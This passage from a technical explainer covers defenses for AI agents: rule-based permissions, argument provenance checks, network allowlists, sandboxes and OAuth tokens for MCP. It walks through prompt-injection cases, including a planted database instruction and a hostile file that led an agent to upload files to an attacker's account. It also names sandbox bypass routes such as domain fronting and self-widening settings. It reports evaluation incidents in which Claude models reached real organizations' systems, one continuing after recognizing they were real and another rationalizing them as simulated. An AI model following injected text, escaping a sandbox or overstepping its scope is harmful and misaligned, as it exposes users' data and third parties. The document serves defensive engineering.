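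For example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in Alice's email "TODOs for the week". The first set of rules permits only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The model that maintains the rules then proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. When the agent learns that the account is called `alice`, the model proposes limiting posts to that account.

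The danger is that a hostile email might persuade the rule-writing model to permit something harmful. Progent therefore separates changes that remove permissions from changes that add them. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules P allow, new rules P′ are a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change that would allow any call the current rules forbid is an expansion and requires approval, which the user can give, refuse or automate. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, checks whether such a call exists. If the current payment limit is $50, a new limit of $30 takes effect at once, but a new limit of $80 needs approval because the solver can find a call, say for $60, that only the new rules allow. In the paper's tests, 6% of changes were expansions.

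Progent's conditions compare a call's arguments with fixed values. They can cap a single refund at $50 but cannot account for earlier refunds on the same order, so the refund tool would still have to track those.

### Finding the smallest set of permissions

Progent relies on a model to determine which permissions a task needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates them from the permissions that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish for other programs. Each permission covers a set of operations. The agent submits its plan as a list of operations, and MiniScope looks for the set of permissions that covers them all while granting the least access.

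The calculation is needed because permissions overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the permission hierarchy. Let x<sub>v</sub> be 1 if the solver selects permission v and 0 if it does not. The solver then minimizes

Σ cost(v) · x<sub>v</sub>

while making sure that at least one selected permission covers each operation in the plan. The cost of a permission is the number of operations it allows. Suppose that a plan has to read a calendar's name and list its events. A general reading permission would cover both but allow 15 operations. Two narrow permissions might allow 2 and 5, for a total cost of 7, so the solver would select the narrow pair.

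MiniScope asks the user to approve permissions the agent doesn't yet have, then checks each call against the approved permissions. It added 1–6% to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

Counting operations is a crude measure of danger. A permission that allows one useful operation and one deletion counts as 2, while a permission that allows the same useful operation and five kinds of reading counts as 6, so the solver would select the one with the deletion. Zhu and colleagues let developers use other weights instead, but somebody then has to decide how heavily to weight a deletion. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also notes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the best answer is unique.

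MiniScope does not restrict the arguments of a tool call. An agent with permission to post in Slack can usually write to anyone in the workspace. In the BillPay example, MiniScope would confirm that the agent may send money and allow the payment to the thief's account.

### Checking where an argument came from

ToolFence deals with that case by fixing the source of each sensitive argument. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model sees the user's request and the reviewed tool definitions and writes a contract for the task. For `send_money`, the contract treats each argument in one of three ways:

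- The value must match one in the request or in a trusted record.
- The value must come from a particular field in the output of a particular tool.
- The agent may choose freely, which suits harmless arguments such as the wording of a note.

The contract also limits how often the agent may make the call. If the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the company named in a certain bill, the recipient must come from that bill, the amount must be $100 and the agent may pay only once. Ordinary code checks each call against these rules, so it rejects a payment to an account number from a web page or a second payment to the right company. When the agent needs a step that the contract left out, a separate model reviews the proposed step and can add it to the contract.

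Li and colleagues tested the parts of this design on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, using Llama 3.3 70B. Without the checks on arguments, the rate of successful attacks rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the ability to add steps, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% for an agent with no protection.

The design treats the user's request as trusted. In one test on payments and old reused permissions, all five wrongly accepted calls came from a single task in which the user's message gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Checking where the number came from can't catch this, because the user supplied it.

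CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, tracks the origin of every value, not only those that a contract mentions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL with the example of an agent that has to message Bob about a 3 p.m. meeting and find his address in a chat channel.

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program to read the channel, extract Bob's address and send the message there.
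2. An interpreter runs the program and attaches a label to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the channel and returns an address. A hostile post might make it return the wrong address, but cannot add a step to the program.
4. Before the message goes out, a rule inspects the label on the address and allows or refuses the call.

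The label stays with the value through each step. In a similar example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an address that a model extracts from an email remains marked as untrusted. The paper's theory guarantees that a change in untrusted data cannot affect any value marked as trusted.

A rule that requires a trusted address blocks Bob's real address as well as the attacker's, because both came from the channel. The user has to supply Bob's address, or the agent has to look it up in a company directory that the rule accepts.

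CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one agent instructs another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The coordinator included a summary of the database in its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, including an instruction that someone had planted in the database, and sent the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers propose passing instructions and data between agents separately, so that the data keep their labels.

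### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) is a common test for such systems, with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. As *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes, the tasks cover banking, Slack, travel and office work. Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, which reaches the agent through a tool's output. The benchmark checks the agent's tool calls and the resulting state, such as the bank balance, to determine whether the attack succeeded. It also records whether the agent finished the user's task.

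| System and model | Attack success, without and with the system | Tasks completed without attacks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | about the same | 6% of rule changes need approval |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 1.63 times the running time |
| CaMeL, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 43.1% | 12.95 times the running time |

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests they generated for ten real applications, so it has no AgentDojo score. The rows for ToolFence and CaMeL both come from Li and colleagues, who have an interest in CaMeL looking slow. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in completed tasks with CaMeL on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. In their tests with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate data channel. The drop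 in completed tasks tended to be smaller with more capable models.

Progent's 1.0% attack success rate is pessimistic in one respect, because its tests approved every expansion of the rules automatically. When the first set of rules stayed fixed, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. When a careful person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded. Progent also left out two travel attacks that steered the agent toward a different but legitimate hotel. It describes these as unrealistic, because an attacker who controls the hotel information could simply change it, and even a person could not tell.

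The AgentDojo benchmark makes coarse controls look better than they are. Li and colleagues classify 524 of its test pairs as attacks that need a different tool and only 85 as attacks on the arguments of a tool the task already uses. A defense that only removes tools that seem unnecessary for the task therefore cut attack success to 1.5%, but it also cut task completion to 48.3%.

These low scores also don't carry over to attacks that unfold over many steps. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of such attacks, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%, which was the best result among the defenses tested but still high. Some of these attacks planted false options in records that the agent had good reason to consult, and each call satisfied the contract.

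### Rules written by people and rules derived from requests

Rules that a model derives from a request are convenient, and the AgentDojo results suggest they are usually good, but they sometimes allow too much. When Zhu and colleagues asked leading commercial models to select the smallest permissions for a plan, the models matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time. Open models matched it 20–34% of the time. Most of the commercial models' errors were overly broad permissions.

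People also write connectors that request more permissions than their tools need. Zhu and colleagues found six that did this for ChatGPT and Claude. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, which the interface presented as read-only, requested permissions that included changing and deleting email. A program that compares the requested permissions with those the tools need can catch this, no matter who wrote the request.

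A larger difficulty for the shop is that Progent, MiniScope, ToolFence and CaMeL all trust the user's request. That's reasonable for a personal assistant, because the user is entitled to decide what it does, but the shop's support agent takes its requests from customers. If a customer asks for $800 on a new card, a model that faithfully turns the request into rules will permit it. The shop has to write its own limits, and rules derived from a request may only tighten them.

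Progent can combine a company's fixed rules with rules written by a model. The fixed rules apply first, and a call they forbid stays forbidden whatever the model writes. In the system built by Millstone and colleagues, the owner of a data source similarly sets the maximum access, and each agent's developer can only reduce it. The system also removes some data from results before the agent sees them, such as a customer's phone number in a record.

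They tested it with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two programs for managing work requests. In the main comparison, the rate at which protected data leaked or a forbidden change went through fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of that decline is harmless, because some of the earlier successes involved a leak. Completion of useful work without a leak rose by an estimated 21.8 percentage points. Four answers still contained a protected value that the agent had never received but had worked out from other information.

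Hand-written rules are best for narrow jobs where mistakes are expensive, such as issuing refunds. Writing them for a general-purpose assistant would take too long, and people would probably give up and allow everything. A few fixed prohibitions still take little effort, though. For example, a user who never wants the assistant to pay a new recipient can write that rule once.

### Choosing a plan that fits the permissions

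All these rules can be exact and still give an agent more access than its task needs, because the agent has already decided how to do the task. Zhou and Zhang conclude that least privilege begins with the choice of plan. They write G for the permissions that the agent has been granted, A(π) for the permissions that plan π requires, and Π<sub>q</sub>(g) for the plans that achieve goal g at an acceptable quality q. The agent should look for

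π ∈ Π<sub>q</sub>(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

In words, it should find a plan that is good enough and needs nothing beyond what it already has.

Suppose the shop's manager asks an agent which products most often arrive broken. The agent is allowed to read refund records and the product list, and to save reports. It considers two plans.

| | Count the refunds | Analyze the emails |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Count refunds marked "broken" for each product | Send a year of customer emails to an outside service that finds complaints |
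| Permissions required | Read refund records, read products, save a report | Read all customer email, send data to the service, save a report |
| Within the grant? | yes | no |

The agent should count the refunds. If it had planned to use the emails instead, MiniScope would have calculated the smallest set of permissions for that plan and asked the manager to approve them. The plan would have needed every permission on the list, and the manager could easily have assumed that answering the question required them.

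Agents often choose tools with more privileges than the task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough. Six of the 11 models selected a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. The paper attributes this to systems that enforce privileges when a call runs but do not show them to the agent while it plans. An agent that knew which permissions each tool needs could take them into account when choosing.

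The shop's refund records omit customers who accepted a replacement mug. If the manager needs those customers counted, counting refunds doesn't meet the quality threshold, and the agent can't meet it with the access it has been granted. The agent can then ask for more access, offer the incomplete count or ask what the manager wants to know. A request to read the replacement records would be much easier to justify than one to read everybody's email.

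An agent may also need to explore before it can tell which plans are possible. Zhou and Zhang suggest first granting limited access for this exploration, then deciding on further access once the agent has a plan. For example, the agent could see which kinds of records the shop keeps without reading any customer's messages. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, can then check the program for the chosen plan before any tool runs. If a sensitive action comes before the required approval, CaMeLoT can reject the program and ask the model for a corrected version.

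Some plans can't be clearly ranked by privilege. One might read sensitive emails on the shop's own computer, while another might send less sensitive order data to an outside company. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so A(π) doesn't show which is smaller. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that ToolPrivBench, a benchmark for overprivileged choices, leaves out cases where the difference in privilege is ambiguous, so its scores can't show how agents handle them. Zhou and Zhang would have the agent present both plans and state what each exposes. The manager can then decide whether customers would mind more if an assistant read their complaints or if an outside company learned what they bought.

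## Allowlists of network destinations

A list of allowed tools does little to limit the shop's coding agent, because the programs it starts from its shell can contact any address the network allows. The shop can instead list the network destinations that the agent's programs may reach and block all others. An egress proxy, a server that all outgoing traffic must pass through, enforces the list.

### Closing every other way out

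The proxy is useful only if programs cannot bypass it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes how its sandbox prevents shell commands from doing so. On Linux, each command runs in its own network namespace, a private copy of the network system with no connection to the real one. On macOS, the operating system blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. For agents in containers, Anthropic suggests removing the network and leaving one channel to a proxy on the host machine. A company that runs agents in a cloud can do the same with a firewall that blocks all outgoing traffic except to the proxy.

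Programs in the sandbox find the proxy through environment variables, which are settings they can read at startup. These variables restrict nothing by themselves. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers ignore them and try to connect directly, which fails even for destinations on the allowlist because the sandbox has no direct route. If someone sets the variables but forgets to remove the direct route, any program that ignores them can reach the whole internet.

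Suppose that the coding agent's list contains only `registry.npmjs.org`, from which JavaScript projects download packages. The agent runs a command to install one.

1. The installer asks the proxy for a connection to `registry.npmjs.org`.
2. The proxy finds that name on the list.
3. It looks up the name's numerical address. Claude Code's proxy refuses names that lead only to local addresses, such as the one where cloud machines can often fetch their own credentials.
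4. The proxy opens the connection and passes encrypted data in both directions until the package has arrived.

The package includes a script that tries to report the installation to `stats.example.com` through the proxy. That host isn't on the allowlist, so the proxy returns an error without contacting it. Claude Code includes the refused hostname in the command's result so that the model can identify what failed. In an interactive session, Claude Code may first prompt the user to allow the new host, unless a strict setting makes the proxy refuse it automatically.

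### What the proxy can read

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption used for addresses that begin with "https". A proxy that doesn't decrypt this traffic can still detect the hostname and port requested, the time of the request, and how much data went in each direction. It can therefore usually distinguish a large upload from a download, but it cannot read the data or tell one customer's account from another's.

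The program itself supplies the hostname that is checked against the allowlist. Because many websites share servers, a program can sometimes name an allowed site when it opens the connection and a different one inside the encrypted request. This technique is called domain fronting, and Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox could use it to reach hosts outside the list.

A proxy that decrypts traffic can compare the two names. It presents its own certificate in place of the website's, reads the request, and sends it on over a second encrypted connection. It can also apply rules about methods, paths and accounts, and add secrets that the agent never holds. The operator has to install the proxy's certificate authority in the agent's environment so that programs there accept the substitute certificate. Every password and document sent through the proxy is readable there, so the operator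 has to protect the proxy accordingly. Claude Code offers decryption as an experimental setting, but only to insert credentials, not to filter content.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. Without network limits, an agent that can read a developer's SSH keys, which log in to other machines, can send them to anyone. Without file limits, the agent can change a script that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access, such as the one that runs whenever a new terminal window opens.

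Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to startup scripts and to its own settings, even inside the project folder where the agent may otherwise write. A user can turn off the file limits and keep the domain allowlist, but Anthropic warns that a command could then edit the settings and widen its own access the next time it runs.

By default, commands in the sandbox can read almost every file on the computer, including files of credentials, unless the user lists the ones to protect. Under this default, only the network limit could have stopped the agent in the February 2026 exercise from sending out the cloud credentials.

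### The defaults in Claude Code, Cowork and Codex

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. The table shows what network access the code run by each agent has, as the companies documented it between May and November 2026.

| Product | Default | If someone opens the network | Rules can name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's machine | Sandbox off, so commands have the machine's own access | With the sandbox on, the list starts empty and new hosts need a decision | hosts and ports |
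| Claude Cowork | Enterprise plans: none. Individual plans: package registries and a few other domains | Package registries, added domains, or nearly everything | domains |
| Codex in the cloud | None once setup is finished | Added domains, a preset list, or everything | domains, and optionally only the methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS |
| Codex on the user's machine | None | Everything, unless the user also turns on a proxy | domains, through that proxy |

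Codex has safer defaults than Claude Code, where a person has to turn the sandbox on and the main protection until then is the permission prompt. If a missing component keeps the sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has set the program to exit instead. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can also request to run it again outside. Administrators can turn off both behaviors, and a company that relies on the sandbox should do so.

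Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, their traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, and code inside the sandbox cannot reconfigure it. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* gives the default for Team plans as no network access in one place and access to package registries in another. The owner of a Team account can check the setting to see which applies.

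OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases of work for Codex in the cloud. First, setup scripts install what the project needs, with full internet access and any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work offline. This keeps the secrets from the agent, but a malicious package that runs during setup would have access to both the secrets and the internet.

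OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option to limit the methods that an agent's web requests can use. A request's method specifies the kind of operation. GET fetches something, HEAD fetches only the information about it, and OPTIONS asks what the server supports, while methods such as POST, PUT and DELETE normally send or change data. By default, Claude Code's proxy can't apply such a rule to encrypted traffic because it doesn't read the method.

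None of these settings covers everything an agent can do over a network. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, but its tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Anthropic tells owners of company accounts that Cowork's network setting doesn't cover web search, web fetching or MCP connections. If an owner turns off network access but connects an MCP server for email, the agent can still email anyone. Changes to the setting apply only to new sessions, so an agent that is already running can still reach a domain after the owner removes it.

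### The right destination and the wrong account

The files leaked from Cowork went to a destination that belonged on the allowlist. A user had given Cowork access to a folder that contained an attacker's file. The file held hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account in Anthropic's file storage. The proxy checked the destination, `api.anthropic.com`, and allowed the upload because Cowork cannot work without that address.

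The hostname identified only the company that would receive the files. The key determined whose account they went into, and the proxy didn't check the key. Similarly, a rule that allows traffic to a bank's website doesn't restrict whose account receives the money.

Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now thinks of each entry as a "capability grant" that covers every function anyone can reach at that domain. This is right about the breadth, but "capability" suggests something narrower, since each of Hardy's capabilities pointed to one object. An entry for a whole domain is more like the Tymshare compiler's license, which covered an entire directory.

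Anthropic fixed the leak with a second proxy, which decrypts traffic to its API. Each Cowork session has its own token, and the proxy passes only requests that carry it, so an upload with the attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks requests whose headers would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, which is a less obvious route for a leak. Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine where Cowork ran its code because Anthropic's servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's, and the attacker's key was valid for a real account.

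The same check would help at other services where strangers can open accounts. For GitHub, the shop could have a decrypting proxy accept only the shop's GitHub token. The preset list of about 70 domains for Codex includes `github.com`, `gitlab.com` and `google.com`. Anthropic's list of approved domains includes `github.com` and the npm registry, which accepts new packages at the same hostname that supplies existing ones.

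But checking the account stops only leaks into someone else's account. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the agent leaked private data through the owner's own GitHub account by writing it into a public repository. To prevent that, the proxy also has to check where in the service the data is going. The proxy in Claude Code's web version does this for Git, a system for storing and sharing versions of code. It verifies a credential that works only for the session, then checks that the agent is sending its changes to the branch the user configured.

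### Test environments that were open to the internet

A network limit can also be missing without anyone noticing. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. In each test, a model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. Irregular, an outside firm, provided the test environments.

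These test environments had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Both companies believed there was no internet access, and Anthropic told the models so in its prompt. The prompt also didn't limit where the models could look. When the models couldn't reach or find what they were looking for in the test environment, they found real systems outside it.

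| Model | What it reached | What it did when signs appeared that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name, including several hundred rows of live data | Recognized in its written reasoning that the systems were real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software registry, where its malicious package stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then concluded that it was simulated |
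| An internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, the earliest in April. Anthropic began the review only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through an unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had noticed the intrusion. The number of affected runs is a poor guide to how long such a mistake can last, because an open connection produces no error message and a model that never needs the connection leaves no trace of it.

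In *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, Paganini (2026) counts four incidents in the assessment Anthropic published in September, all caused by the same misconfiguration.

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, but by the end of August it described them as both. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes part of the behavior to motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence so as to keep believing in the simulation, and part to a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The operational failure still explains why the models could reach anyone at all. Anthropic found that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment, which nobody had verified.

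The changes since then mostly add further layers:

- By default, a cybersecurity test runs in a sealed sandbox that can reach only the model's own API. Testers confirm this before every evaluation.
- Before a series of runs, the model under test tries to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- A monitor watches the runs live. In Anthropic's internal tests, it blocks an attempt to escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
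- Testers confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents with an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it.
- Prompts give an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of a claim that there is no access.

The last change is the easiest to make, and it is to tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access. A model that has been told it has no internet access has some reason to treat every website it finds as part of the exercise. An instruction not to use the internet avoids this problem because it still applies if the network turns out to be open, but a model may ignore it.

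These practices are for cases where the network should be closed. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access. Anthropic says that before such tests it will work with the testers to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its declared scope.

Before its coding agent starts work, the shop could run a short script in the agent's environment that requests a page from an address not on the allowlist. If the page arrives, the shop could refuse to start the agent.

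### Agents that need the open web

A coding agent may need only a package registry and a code host. It is harder to write an allowlist for a research agent because the agent can't know which sites hold the answer until it has looked. Anthropic warns companies that allow only listed hosts to expect some failures when Claude retrieves the full text of scientific articles, since an open-access copy may be on any site. OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains for a coding project can also take trial and error. If every gap in the list stops the work, people will eventually switch to allowing all domains.

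An allowlist can be shorter if the agent reads web pages from a cache instead of visiting each site. By default, Codex on a user's machine searches a cache that OpenAI maintains, so the agent can look things up while its shell stays offline. The agent doesn't see changes an attacker has just made to a live page, but cached pages may still contain hostile text. OpenAI requires its own staff's Codex agents to fetch web pages from the cache. For other traffic, it allows expected destinations, blocks some, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

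Allowing only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests is a reasonable compromise for sites the agent must read directly. It prevents ordinary uploads, including the one in the Cowork case. A GET request can still carry data in its URL, but if the domain is on the allowlist, the data goes to the site's operator, who is usually not the attacker. If the agent can reach any domain, the attacker can run the receiving site, and the rule gives much less protection. The rule also blocks some harmless work, since Git uses POST requests even to download a repository.

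Rules can also restrict more than the domain. Superconductor, a small vendor of agent software, lets customers limit a rule to paths with a given prefix, such as `/api/v1`, and makes new rules read-only by default. In Claude Code's auto mode, the model lists the hosts that a command needs, a second model reviews the list together with the command, and the permission ends when the command does. This suits work that keeps needing new sites, but the boundary again depends on a model's judgment. An administrator who wants a fixed boundary can lock the allowlist, and Claude Code then refuses such requests.

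For research that involves private data, the shop can divide the work between two agents. Suppose the manager wants to know whether other shops' mugs break in transit, and how those shops pack them. One agent, which has no access to the shop's records, searches the open web and writes a report. A second agent, which has no network access or tools that send messages, compares the report with the refund records. A hostile web page could make the comparison wrong, but the second agent would have no way to send the records out. If the second agent needs more information, the manager should write the follow-up question, because one written by the agent could carry customers' details into the first agent's searches.

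## Access tokens and how an agent obtains one

A network allowlist determines which services an agent can contact. Each service then checks the credential sent with a request and decides whether to carry the request out. The kind of credential affects how well the service can make that decision and how much damage someone could do with a copy of the credential.

### Passwords, API keys and access tokens

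Suppose the shop's manager wants an assistant to send email from the manager's account. If the manager gives the assistant the account's password, the assistant can do everything the manager can, including changing the password. The mail service can't distinguish the assistant from the manager, and the manager can revoke the assistant's access only by changing the password.

An API key belongs to a program, so the manager can cancel it without changing the password. But many keys give access to a whole account, and they usually work until someone cancels them. An access token represents one limited grant of access and usually expires by itself.

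| | Password | API key | Access token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands for | a person | a program or an account | one grant of access |
| Usual reach | everything the person can do | often the whole account, though some services allow limits | the named scopes, ideally at one service |
| Usual lifetime | until the person changes it | until someone cancels it | minutes or hours |
| How a program gets it | the person types it in | someone copies it from a settings page | an authorization server issues it |

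Most access tokens come from OAuth, a family of standards for giving an application access to a service. As *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) explains, the owner of an account authorizes the application to receive a token with a limited scope, instead of sharing a password with it. The manager's assistant would need this consent. The shop's support agent acts for the shop, so its application can skip the consent and request a token with its own credentials.

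That application still has to keep a long-lived secret for requesting tokens, but it sends the secret only to the authorization server. The other services receive tokens that soon expire.

API keys remain common partly because some systems accept nothing else. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) gives the example of a company whose data warehouse supports OAuth but whose automation software accepts only a fixed key. An agent that uses both systems needs an OAuth token for the first and a fixed key for the second.

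### The fields of a token

Some access tokens are random strings that only the authorization server can interpret. Others are signed documents that a service can read for itself, usually in a format called a JSON Web Token. Decoded, a token for the shop's support agent might contain these fields, along with a few others such as a serial number:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.mugshop.example",
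  "sub": "support-agent",
  "aud": "https://refunds.mugshop.example",
  "scope": "orders:read refunds:issue",
  "exp": 1796465700
}
```

The last number is 10:15 UTC on December 5, 2026, written as seconds since the start of 1970. Anyone who gets hold of the token can read the fields, because the format encodes them without encrypting them, but changing them invalidates the signature.

| Field | Meaning | Attack it limits |
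|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | the authorization server that issued the token | an attacker issues tokens from a different authorization server |
| `sub` (subject) | the principal the token stands for | one principal's token opens another's records |
| `aud` (audience) | the service that should accept the token | someone who obtains the token at one service uses it at another |
| `scope` | the operations the token covers | a tricked agent tries to change bank details with a token for refunds |
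| `exp` (expiry) | when the token stops working | a thief finds an old token in a log and uses it |

A field in a token helps only if the service checks it. A refund server that verifies the signature and the expiry but ignores the audience will accept a token that the shop's login server issued for the photo library.

Expiry is also needed because a service that checks signed tokens by itself can't detect that one has been revoked. If the shop discovers a leak at 10:05 and revokes the token, the service will keep accepting it until it expires at 10:15. The service can instead check the token with the authorization server on every call. Revocation then takes effect immediately, but no calls go through if the authorization server is down.

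None of the fields mentions order 1182 or the $50 limit. The refund tool still has to enforce both.

### Bearer tokens and sender-bound tokens

Model Context Protocol uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A client, the part of the agent's application that connects to a server, must send its token in a header of every request and never in the address, because addresses tend to end up in logs and browser histories. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* warns that requests with a stolen token look legitimate to the server, and recommends short-lived tokens to limit the damage.

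Short lifetimes help less if the thief also finds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a client uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. For applications that can't keep a secret, such as most desktop programs, the specification therefore requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token whenever the client uses it.

A sender-bound token works only together with a private key that the rightful client holds. One way to bind a token is DPoP (short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an OAuth extension that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet standards, published in 2023. It works as follows:

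1. The client creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. When it requests a token, it proves that it has the private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
3. With each request to the service, the client sends the token and a fresh proof. The proof names the request's method and address, the time and the token, and the client signs it with the private key.
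4. The service checks the signature and compares the key with the fingerprint in the token.

A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign a proof. A copied proof works only for the same method and address, and only for a short time. The service can also refuse a proof it has already seen.

Mutual TLS binds the token to the encrypted connection instead. Normally only the server presents a certificate when a connection opens. With mutual TLS the client presents one too, and the token contains the fingerprint of the client's certificate. This works poorly with an egress proxy that decrypts traffic, because the proxy opens its own connection to the service and doesn't have the client's private key. A DPoP proof is sent in a header, so it can pass through such a proxy unchanged.

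In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an agent sent a file of cloud credentials to an outside address. If the credentials had been sender-bound, the recipient couldn't have used them, provided that the private key wasn't in the same file. But sender binding doesn't stop an agent from misusing its own token. If injected text causes the support agent to refund the wrong order, the application will still sign a valid proof for the request.

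### The MCP authorization flow

The Model Context Protocol bases its authorization on OAuth 2.1, a draft that consolidates OAuth 2.0 and later security advice. Suppose the manager's assistant connects to a mail service's MCP server for the first time. The client sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it and returns directions:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
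  resource_metadata="https://mcp.mail.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="mail:send"
```

To find the authorization server, the client fetches the document at the address in the header. The document lists one or more authorization servers, and the client picks one, here `https://login.mail.example`. It then fetches that server's description, which gives the addresses for granting consent and collecting tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the description to contain the same issuer name that the client used to look it up. A description from `attacker.example` that gives its issuer as `honest.example` fails this check.

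All these addresses come from a server that the client has no reason to trust yet. A malicious MCP server could list an address inside a company's network, and a client running on that network might fetch cloud credentials from it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends blocking private addresses and suggests sending these lookups through an egress proxy.

Next, the client identifies itself. The authorization server may never have heard of this assistant, so the client gives a web address as its name. The assistant's developer publishes a short document there:

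```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Desk Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"]
}
```

The authorization server fetches this client ID metadata document. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the server to check that the `client_id` exactly matches the document's address and that the document lists the redirect address, where the browser will deliver the result. These checks show that whoever controls `assistant.example` has approved that redirect address, but not that the assistant is trustworthy.

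Before the client opens the manager's browser, it prepares a safeguard called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). It generates a random secret v and computes

c = SHA-256(v)

SHA-256 is a hash function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The client keeps v and sends only c, encoded as text. The rest of the flow goes like this:

1. The client opens the authorization server's page in the browser. The request includes c, the scope `mail:send` and a `resource` parameter with the address of the MCP server.
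2. The manager signs in and sees a page that names the assistant and the access it wants. The password goes to the authorization server and never to the assistant.
3. The manager approves. The authorization server sends the browser to the redirect address with a one-time code and, in most cases, its own issuer name.
4. The client compares that name with the one it recorded earlier and stops if they differ.
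5. The client sends the code, v and the `resource` parameter to the authorization server.
6. The authorization server computes SHA-256(v). If the result equals c, it issues an access token for that MCP server, and perhaps a refresh token.
7. The client repeats its original request with the token, and the MCP server checks the token before doing anything.

PKCE matters because the code passes through the browser, often to a port on the user's own computer, where another program might intercept it. That program would have the code and perhaps the challenge c, but not the verifier v. If an authorization server's description doesn't mention PKCE, the client must refuse to continue.

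The `resource` parameter determines the token's audience. Clients must send it even to authorization servers that don't support it, and MCP servers must reject tokens that weren't issued for them. If the authorization server ignores the parameter, a compliant MCP server may therefore have to reject a legitimate client. A developer in a hurry could make the connection appear to work by deleting the audience check.

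In step 7, an invalid or expired token gets the same 401 response as a missing one. If the token is valid but too narrow, the server responds with 403 and lists the scopes required. A client acting for a user should then request a broader token, a process called step-up authorization.

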